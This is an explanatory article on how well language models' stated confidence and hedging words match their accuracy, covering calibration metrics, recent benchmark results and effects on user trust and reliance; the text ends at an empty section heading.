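# How language models express uncertainty in words, how well it is calibrated, and how it affects users' trust

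## What does it mean for a model's stated confidence to be calibrated?

A language model is a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. These models sometimes get facts wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so a reader who cannot check an answer has little basis for judging it except how sure it sounds. Suppose someone asks when the Suez Canal opened. The model may answer flatly, "The Suez Canal opened in 1869." It may hedge, "I think the Suez Canal opened in 1869, but I'm not sure." Or it may attach a number, "1869, and I am 70% confident." All three answers give the same correct year, but most people would not treat them alike.

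The hedged answer and the numbered one both contain verbalised uncertainty, which is any statement a model makes in its output about how sure it is. "I think" and "I'm not sure" are hedges, phrases that weaken a claim. The 70% is a stated percentage, which a model normally gives only when asked. Research on the subject is recent. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state a confidence level with its answers to arithmetic problems. They knew of no earlier work that had got calibrated statements of this kind from a model. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) counted 53 publications on verbalised uncertainty, most of which covered only confidence stated as a number.

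### Confidence that never reaches the page

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence without relying on what it says about its confidence. Before each word, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, take the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, rescale them to add up to 1, and use the largest as the model's confidence. They also use a cruder method that needs no access to the model's inner workings. They ask the same question ten times and count how often each answer appears. If seven of the ten answers are B, the confidence is 0.7.

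Next-word probabilities take little computation but are hard to interpret when the answer is a sentence because, as Lin and colleagues point out, they apply to a wording rather than a claim. "Opened in 1869", "was inaugurated in 1869" and "has been in use since 1869" split the probability, so each can score low even if the model would never give another year. Many commercial models do not expose these probabilities. Measuring agreement among repeated answers works better when the phrasing varies, since one can count two wordings of the same year as one answer, but it multiplies the computation needed for every question.

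Verbalised uncertainty needs only a single answer from any model, and it is the only one of these signals that an ordinary user sees. It may not match the others. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the long lists of numbers that models compute while they work, and found that information about whether the answer was likely to be right lay along one direction and stated confidence along another, almost at right angles to it. A stated percentage is therefore not simply a readout of what the model has encoded about its own accuracy, so one has to test it against outcomes.

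### Calibration and how to measure it

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with the share of answers that are right at that level of confidence. In symbols, for every level p:

Pr(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p

A model's stated confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are right. For example, of 100 answers given with 45% confidence, about 45 should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single right or wrong answer can't prove that a stated confidence of 70% was mistaken. A model is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than the share of right answers, and underconfident if it is lower.

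The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ over bins b of [n(b) / N] × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the number of all answers. Take a model that answers 200 questions. To 100 of its answers it attaches 90%, and 70 of those are right. To the other 100 it attaches 60%, and 60 of those are right. The answers at 60% are perfectly calibrated and the answers at 90% are overconfident by 20 points, so

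ECE = 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

The stated number is ten points off on average, although it is not ten points off for any actual answer.

The vertical bars in the formula stop overconfidence in one bin from cancelling underconfidence in another. If 80 of the answers at 60% in the example were right, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 75%. The average signed error, which leaves out the bars, would be zero, but ECE would be 0.20. The signed average is still useful because it shows the direction of the error, which ECE does not show. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports both and calls the signed average the "calibration gap".

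The changed example also shows a weakness of ECE. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, all 200 answers would fall into it and the ECE would drop from 0.20 to 0 without any change in the answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and warn that the result depends on the choice of bins. Lin and colleagues had put equal numbers of answers in each bin. ECE figures from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

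Hedges add another difficulty because the formula needs numbers. According to the linguistic studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Terranova and colleagues handle this by asking native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase conveys, fitting a probability curve to the replies, and using the curve to spread each of the model's answers over several bins. This reflects the range of meanings better than setting "probably" to 0.7, but the resulting ECE is only as reliable as the speakers' interpretations.

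### Why perfect calibration can be useless

If the model instead gave 65% confidence for every one of the original 200 answers, its ECE would be exactly 0, a perfect score, because 130 of them (65%) are right. Before, an answer at 60% deserved somewhat more doubt than one at 90%, but now the stated confidence would tell the user nothing about which answers to doubt. *CALIBER* (2026) warns against relying on ECE alone for this reason.

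This problem also occurs in practice. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence. Its ECE fell, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than before, because the model kept using the same few confidence values and only shifted among them.

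A model that always states the same confidence can be calibrated only if that number is chosen after its accuracy is known. As a baseline, Lin and colleagues picked the single best percentage for a set of addition and subtraction problems, on which GPT-3's median accuracy was 21%. They then applied it to a different set, on which the median was 65%, and it was off by 31 points.

The constant 65% lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. In the original example, the right answer has the higher confidence in 31% of such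 pairs, the wrong one does in 20%, and the rest are ties. This gives an AUROC of 0.555, so the 90s and 60s discriminated only slightly better than chance.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels. If the model wrote 70% wherever it now writes 90%, its calibration would be perfect and its AUROC would still be 0.555. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for this reason, arguing that stated percentages are often in the right order but on the wrong scale. However, AUROC cannot reveal overconfidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's stated confidence in its forecasts and a small classifier reading the model's internal state discriminated equally well (one had an AUROC of 0.758, the other 0.756), but the ECE of the stated confidence was about twice as high.

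Good calibration does not by itself let anyone filter out a model's mistakes. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and discriminates between right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, which they consider typical for factual questions. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. Even at an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28% of them. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions.

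### The Brier score

The Brier score takes each answer by itself and needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. In the example, 70 of the 100 answers at 90% are right, so they average (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. Of the 100 answers at 60%, 60 are right, so they average (60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.24. The overall score is 0.245. If the model had stated 65% confidence for every answer, the score would be 0.2275.

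| Stated confidence on the same 200 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 100 answers, 60% on 100 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 65% on all 200 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| 70% on 100 answers, 60% on 100 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |

The uninformative 65% beats the informative but overconfident original, and only the combination of calibration and discrimination beats both. To see why, one can split the score into parts. *Calibration in Context* (2026) writes it as miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. For confidence levels that fall into groups, *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the terms, which go back to a 1973 paper by Murphy:

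- miscalibration: the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averaged over all answers
- discrimination: the squared gap between each group's accuracy and overall accuracy, averaged in the same way
- uncertainty: a × (1 − a), where a is overall accuracy

For the original answers, this gives 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245. The overconfidence at 90% adds 0.02 to the score, and the difference in accuracy between the two groups (70% and 60%) subtracts only 0.0025. Nearly all of the score is the uncertainty term, which depends only on accuracy, not on the model's stated confidence, and is largest (0.25) when half the answers are right.

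For this reason, a low Brier score does not prove good calibration. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives examples from simulated medical forecasts. Forecasts of osteoporosis, a fairly rare condition, had a median score of 0.064 even though every one was ten points too high. Forecasts of smoking that matched the true probabilities exactly scored 0.168. A ten-point error in a forecast adds only 0.01 to the expected score, whereas a perfect forecaster's expected score rises by 0.07 when the true probability goes from 10% to 20%.

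This problem is worse with language models. Hoessly advises comparing Brier scores only on the same data, which works in medicine because the patient's outcome is the same whoever makes the forecast. With a language model, the outcome is whether its own answer is right, so two models given identical questions have different outcomes and different uncertainty terms. The more accurate model may therefore score better without being better calibrated. A less accurate model can also score better. A model that guesses at random among four options and attaches 25% to each guess has an expected score of 0.1875, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculate for their baseline. That is better than the 0.245 of the model above, which is right 65% of the time.

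The Brier score is still useful because its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one, which is why people also use it to train models. But it should be reported with ECE, AUROC and accuracy. Readers also need to check which version a study uses, because *Calibration in Context* adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, which doubles every figure when there are two outcomes.

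### Matching the truth and matching the model

All these measures compare confidence with the facts. A different standard compares it with the model's own internal confidence, and researchers call a match of that kind faithfulness. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define it for a response as

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

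with the average running over the claims in the response. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to the claim from the wording alone. For internal confidence they put the question to the model 20 more times and take the share of new answers that do not contradict the original one.

Suppose 12 of 20 further answers put the opening of the Suez Canal in 1869 and eight name other years, so internal confidence is 0.6. The flat answer, with a decisiveness close to 1, has a faithfulness of about 0.6. The hedged answer would score 1 if readers took it to mean 60%. An answer so heavily hedged that readers took it to mean 10% would score 0.5, even though 1869 is correct. Across many answers, a model that always answers flatly has an average faithfulness equal to its mean internal confidence, which may be high. The 2024 paper therefore averages within ten bands of internal confidence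 first, which gives such a model a score of 0.5.

A model's stated confidence can be faithful but poorly calibrated, or calibrated but unfaithful. A model that answers 1896 every time, without hedging, is perfectly faithful even though the answer is wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias call such cases "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge will fix them. The constant 65% in the earlier example is calibrated, but it is unfaithful when the model's internal confidence varies from question to question. Lin and colleagues similarly noted in 2022 that a model could be calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person, even if its stated confidence had no link to its own internal state.

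Yona, Geva and Matias argue that faithfulness is the more attainable goal, because a model only has to put into words a signal it already contains, while separating truth from error may require information it does not have. The argument is sound, but how much faithfulness helps the reader depends on how often the model is consistently wrong, since a faithful report of misplaced confidence is still misleading.

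Whether a hedge is calibrated also depends on whose reading of it counts. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) use the model's own confidence instead of human readings. For each phrase, they average the model's internal confidence in the sentences where the phrase occurs, then test whether that average is stable across tasks. By their standard, "perhaps" would be a meaningful signal if a model reliably used it only when nearly certain, but an ordinary reader would have no way of knowing that "perhaps" meant this.

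### Trust and reliance

Much of the evidence about users depends on the distinction between trust and reliance. Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, meaning their reported belief that it is dependable or their willingness to use it. Reliance is the user's behaviour, meaning whether they accept, check or reject an answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

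Users' trust in a source and their reliance on it can differ, so neither can be inferred from the other. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students about explanations from human experts and from AI. The students distrusted the AI but relied on it because it was available at night and nobody would judge their questions. One said of it, "I use it way more than I probably should". They trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a questionnaire about trust may miss what people do. Records of real conversations preserve what users write next but show little about their beliefs and later decisions, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes. According to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), many researchers have concluded that designers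 should aim for appropriate reliance rather than as much trust as possible.

A user who accepts all 200 answers accepts 70 errors. Accepting only the answers with 90% stated confidence reduces that to 30 errors but also discards 60 correct answers. A user with time to check 100 answers could check those with 60% stated confidence and, if checking always works, find 40 of the 70 errors. If every answer had a stated confidence of 65%, the user would have no basis for choosing which to check, and 100 random checks would find 35 errors on average.

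## How well do stated percentages match how often models are right?

The 200 answers in that example are invented. Real models have usually stated percentages that were too high, often by much more than 20 points, although the best recent models state percentages close to their actual accuracy on some tests.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage. They measured how often it was right on each type of addition and subtraction problem, and used that success rate as the correct confidence for every problem of that type. If GPT-3 solved 30% of one type, they trained it to write "30%" for every example of that type. The method is crude because it ignores differences in difficulty within a type. They acknowledge that it could assign low confidence even to 10 × 10 = 100, because GPT-3 failed most two-digit multiplications.

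"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 examples to state how likely its answers were to be right, then tested it on unfamiliar problems. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, its stated percentages had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better). The best constant percentage from the training problems scored 0.341, and GPT-3's next-word probabilities scored 0.374. On multiplication and division, the stated percentages scored 0.155, slightly worse than the constant at 0.153 and clearly worse than the next-word probabilities at 0.104.

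Chatbots are trained further using people's ratings of answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which tends to make their next-word probabilities less well calibrated. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the percentages these models state are better calibrated than those probabilities. Where companies did not reveal the probabilities, the researchers estimated them from ten answers to each question.

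On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated percentages had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for its estimated probabilities. On science exam questions the two were nearly equal (0.201 and 0.219), and on questions about popular misconceptions both were poor (0.350 and 0.445). Claude 1's stated percentages were less well calibrated than its estimated probabilities on the science questions (0.265 compared with 0.216). Stated percentages were usually better calibrated, but outside trivia the estimated probabilities were themselves poorly calibrated.

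*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on harder material, including arithmetic word problems, law and ethics. When asked simply for an answer and a confidence level, the models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) ranging from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4. They mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. Even GPT-4, the best of the five, had an average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of only 0.627, so its stated confidence was a weak guide to which answers to doubt.

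A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even when its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. When told to reason step by step through school mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time, for an ECE of 0.064.

### ConfidenceBench

All of those models are now old. In July 2026 ffrench-Constant and colleagues published ConfidenceBench, a test of 15 more recent ones. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, which the first author wrote by hand and keeps private so that they cannot end up in training data. There are 50 in each of four categories:

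- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over
- mathematics with several steps, where one slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter novel
- unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026

Each model answered every question three times. The researchers asked for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 100 meant certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. When a model refused to answer, they recorded a random answer at 25% confidence. Most refusals were on word lookup, and most were for copyright reasons.

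The table gives the averages over the three runs. The last column, added here, shows the Brier score a model would get if it gave its overall accuracy, a, as its confidence in every answer. That score is a × (1 − a).

| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 |
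| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.190 |
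| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 and the four models below it in the table scored worse than the random guesser's 0.1875. The guesser's low accuracy improves its score, so the last column gives a fairer comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 clearly beats its figure in that column, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly match theirs, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite falls far short. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated percentages were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and a user would have done better to ignore them and remember that the model was right 55% of the time.

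The same column shows that, of the two leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview owes more of its score to being right often. Claude Opus 4.6 was right less often, but its stated percentages brought its score 0.079 below the constant-confidence figure, compared with 0.040 for Gemini.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues suggest that leading models can match or exceed the human baseline. That baseline is one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question. One person cannot stand for people in general, and the models' lead of 0.002 is smaller than their own variation from run to run. The volunteer's percentages were also more informative than any model's, at 0.103 below the constant-confidence figure. Internet access may explain this, since people who look something up usually know whether they have found it.

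Some of the errors were underconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, and on the unknowable questions the strong models tended to state 25% but picked the right option far more often. A model that states 25% and is right 40% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.2625, which is worse than the random guesser's.

This underconfidence is hard to interpret. If models can beat chance on an unknowable question, the options must contain clues (some colours are likelier for a kiosk than others), and a perfectly calibrated model would take those into account. But the request gave 25 as the number for a guess, so the models may have been following instructions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues accept that the wording may have influenced the percentages, and they consider underconfidence preferable to overconfidence for most uses.

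They also ran GPT-5 at three settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. They conclude that reasoning broadly improves calibration, but the evidence is thin. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.016, 0.006 and 0.010, so the difference between standard and high is smaller than the noise, and the difference between low and standard is not much larger than it. They also conclude that larger models are better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation. This holds for the Claude and Gemini models, but GPT-5 at low effort scored worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini and Nano.

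The test uses 50 short English questions per category, so it provides little evidence about long answers or other languages. It also leaves out forecasts of real events, which a test called KalshiBench covers.

### Humanity's Last Exam since early 2025

ConfidenceBench has only one round of results, so it cannot show a trend. The best source for that is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 questions at the level of a graduate specialist, in more than a hundred subjects. Models give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer.

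Its calibration error is a root-mean-square error rather than the ECE. This measure squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The 200 invented answers have a gap of 20 points in one half and none in the other, which gives an ECE of 10 points and a root-mean-square error of 14.

| Period | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
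|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| | OpenAI o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| | DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73 |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
| | GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| Late 2026 | Most accurate model | 54.8% | 39 |
| | Model with the lowest error | 46.5% | 20 |

The 2025 figures come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the study. The February 2026 figures come from the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the latest ones from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. Since early 2025, the error of the most accurate model has fallen from 73 to 39, and the lowest error of any model from 73 to 20. The lowest error was already 34 on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard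 in August 2025.

Part of this fall comes from models answering more questions correctly rather than stating better percentages. A model that always states 93% has an error of 90 if it is right 3% of the time, and an error of 38 if it is right 55% of the time. Those errors are almost the same as GPT-4o's and the current leader's, so higher accuracy alone could account for the whole difference between the two models.

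Differences in accuracy do not explain all the differences in calibration error on the leaderboard. Two current models answer 46.5% and 46.4% of the questions correctly, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. GPT-5's average stated confidence was at most about 75%, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the root-mean-square error. So some models do state lower percentages on these questions than GPT-4o did, while others have mainly become more accurate.

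The way the questions were chosen also made the early figures look worse. Contributors had to submit questions that leading models of the time got wrong (or, for multiple choice, answered no better than chance). Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence for 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. If a test keeps only those 20 questions, the model will appear to state 80% confidence and never be right. Later models played no part in the selection, so it distorts their results less. Faulty answer keys also make models look overconfident, because they mark some right answers wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the keys for the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's makers have since been revising it.

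Scale Labs describes the high early calibration errors, combined with low accuracy, as strong evidence that models hallucinate, or make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) rejects calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that invents every answer and gives each one 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that is always right but gives 0% confidence has the highest possible error. The objection is correct by definition, but it doesn't change the conclusion about GPT-4o, which was almost always wrong on these questions and almost always sounded sure.

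### Two other tests from late 2026

The newest models still differ widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on questions they had to answer from evidence. The stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98%, but the model was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its stated percentages were between 90% and 100%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

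The gap was far larger on a much harder task. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested a model on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model's stated chances of settling each conjecture averaged 62% and were never below 50%, but it settled nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

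The percentages were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model gave 26 conjectures a chance of 70% or more, and these included six of its nine successes. Someone who could try only 26 would have done well to choose these, although the model succeeded on far fewer of them than its percentages implied. With only nine successes, however, one or two more in the lower group would have weakened the pattern considerably.

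### How much the wording of the request matters

A model might state a different percentage if the request were worded differently. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues tested this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (January 2026) on 11 models, including GPT-4o and several open models. They kept each question fixed and worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They then measured how much the confidence changed in cases where the answer kept its meaning.

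Stated percentages hardly changed across the mild paraphrases that Xia and colleagues tested. The percentages scored 0.99 for robustness on science questions and 0.98 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across wordings, so the percentages typically varied by one or two points. Xia and colleagues note that bolder paraphrases are hard to write without changing the meaning.

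The percentages were steady, but they did not match how often the answers were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.15 on the science questions and 0.61 on PopQA. The percentages also depended little on which answer the model gave. Xia and colleagues drew ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the confidence in the largest group with that in the smallest. After subtracting the ordinary variation within the largest group, the difference averaged only 3 points on the science questions and 7 on PopQA. If a model answers 1869 in one reply and 1896 in another, it may well attach nearly the same percentage to both, although at least one is wrong.

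On the same questions, the researchers also asked the model whether its answer was true and measured the probability it gave to the word "True". This signal did better, with differences of 18 and 25 points. Stated percentages seem to reflect how hard the question looks more than how good the answer is. The usual measures may not show this. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a confidence score that depended only on the difficulty of the question had an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score helps a user decide which questions to check, but not which of two conflicting answers to believe.

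Changing what a prompt asks the model to do affects calibration much more than rewording the prompt. Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its four best guesses with a probability for each, instead of a single guess. On the science questions, its ECE fell from 0.234 to 0.065, and GPT-4's fell from 0.201 to 0.056. When they let GPT-3.5 answer first and asked for its confidence in a second message, its ECE rose to 0.340. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* also found that the scores' reliability depends strongly on how the model is asked for them.

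This is consistent with the January 2026 result, because a paraphrase doesn't change the task, while asking for four guesses makes the model consider alternatives and divide its confidence among them. But no format is best for every model. Xiong and colleagues compared five formats and found that asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 improved most consistently when it judged its answer in a separate conversation.

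Better formats also improved calibration more than discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. To measure discrimination, Tian and colleagues kept only the most confident answers and averaged their accuracy over every possible cut-off. Asking GPT-3.5 for four guesses on the science questions removed nearly three quarters of the calibration error but raised this average only from 0.744 to 0.763.

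## Do models' hedging words carry the confidence readers take from them?

Few people ask a chatbot for a percentage, so most of the uncertainty they see is expressed in words. These hedges help only if the model hedges more on answers it is likely to get wrong and readers take from each phrase roughly the confidence it stands for. Most models meet the first condition weakly, and the second is hard to meet even when people talk to each other.

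### Do models hedge more when they are wrong?

The models of 2023 hardly ever hedged unless told to. Yona and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini to answer factual questions in one full sentence. None of the models expressed any uncertainty, although their repeated answers to the same question sometimes disagreed. Their faithfulness scores, which measure how well a model's wording matches its internal confidence, were between 0.52 and 0.57. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. When instructed to hedge uncertain answers, the models did hedge, but often where they were confident. The best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on a set with many questions about obscure people and things. No model scored above 0.59 on questions that search users had asked.

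A year later, *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 16 models and ten sets of questions. Without an instruction to hedge, the models' average scores ran from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best instruction for each set, they ran from 0.50 to 0.62, but this range overstates the models' performance because the researchers picked the best instruction after seeing the results. The researchers also compared how decisive each model's wording was on each set with its internal confidence. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation was between −0.22 and 0.23, which is close to no relationship.

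Commercial products behaved similarly. In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. According to Ulmer and colleagues, ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), the newest test of unprompted hedging, found more of it than earlier tests did. Five open models, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, answered 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one that left out its subject, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The hedges carried some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, but the AUROC was only 0.56. On these figures, a reader who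 checked every hedged answer would check about 17% of all answers and catch about 25% of the errors.

The share of unhedged errors depends on what counts as a hedge. The raters used three categories, and the middle one included both plain statements and answers containing "likely" or "generally", so some of the answers that Sadi and colleagues count as unhedged contained a word that many readers would take as a sign of doubt. The models were also told to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. These factors less easily explain the result for incomplete questions. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they guessed and were wrong, they hedged 27% of the time, compared with 22% for wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

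*MRI-Eval* (2026) analysed 5,460 free-text answers that four models gave to test questions about the physics and operation of MRI scanners, and found that hedging predicted errors no better than chance.

### Hedges turned into numbers

Comparing hedges with stated percentages requires putting both on the same scale. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four models write answers at five intended levels of confidence, from high confidence down to a refusal. They sampled 10,000 of these sentences and paid crowd workers to rate how confident each sounded from 0 to 100, collecting five ratings per sentence. They used the ratings from workers who had clearly followed the instructions to set a normal range for each level, discarded ratings outside that range, and kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. They then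 trained a small language model to rate confidence, using excluded sentences, and tested it on the ones they had kept. Its scores typically differed from the average human rating by about 7 points.

People's ratings varied more than this scale suggests, because only 12,762 of the 50,000 were kept. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others probably came from people who interpreted the phrase differently. Tao and colleagues concede that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable ratings for "I believe the answer is apple".

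They then tested models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5 Mini answers only about 20% of them correctly. The table gives ECE first (lower is better) and AUROC second (higher is better).

| | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, told to hedge | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.48 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 0.81 | 0.29 / 0.81 |
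| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.20 / 0.82 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 / 0.51 | 0.19 / 0.70 | 0.46 / 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.57 | 0.68 / 0.56 |

Adding one sentence that told Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge if uncertain cut its error by almost two thirds and made its hedges far more informative than its percentages. The same sentence had almost no effect on GPT-5, whose percentages were more informative than its hedges. Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need explicit prompting to express it in hedges. That conclusion fits Claude much better than GPT-5, although GPT-5's hedges improved when it could reason before answering.

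The AUROC figures count a refusal as zero confidence, so a model that replies "I don't know" where it would otherwise have been wrong gets a higher AUROC without hedging anything. Some of the discrimination in the table may therefore come from refusals.

Yona and colleagues had tried the same added sentence in 2024 with little success. The newer models may follow it better, but the two studies also measured different things. Yona and colleagues compared the wording with the model's internal confidence, while Tao and colleagues compared it with the facts. Terranova and colleagues, who also compared wording with the facts, found that hedges were better calibrated than stated percentages in smaller open models on multiple-choice questions. Both were less well calibrated than the models' next-word probabilities.

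### Does it matter which hedge a model uses?

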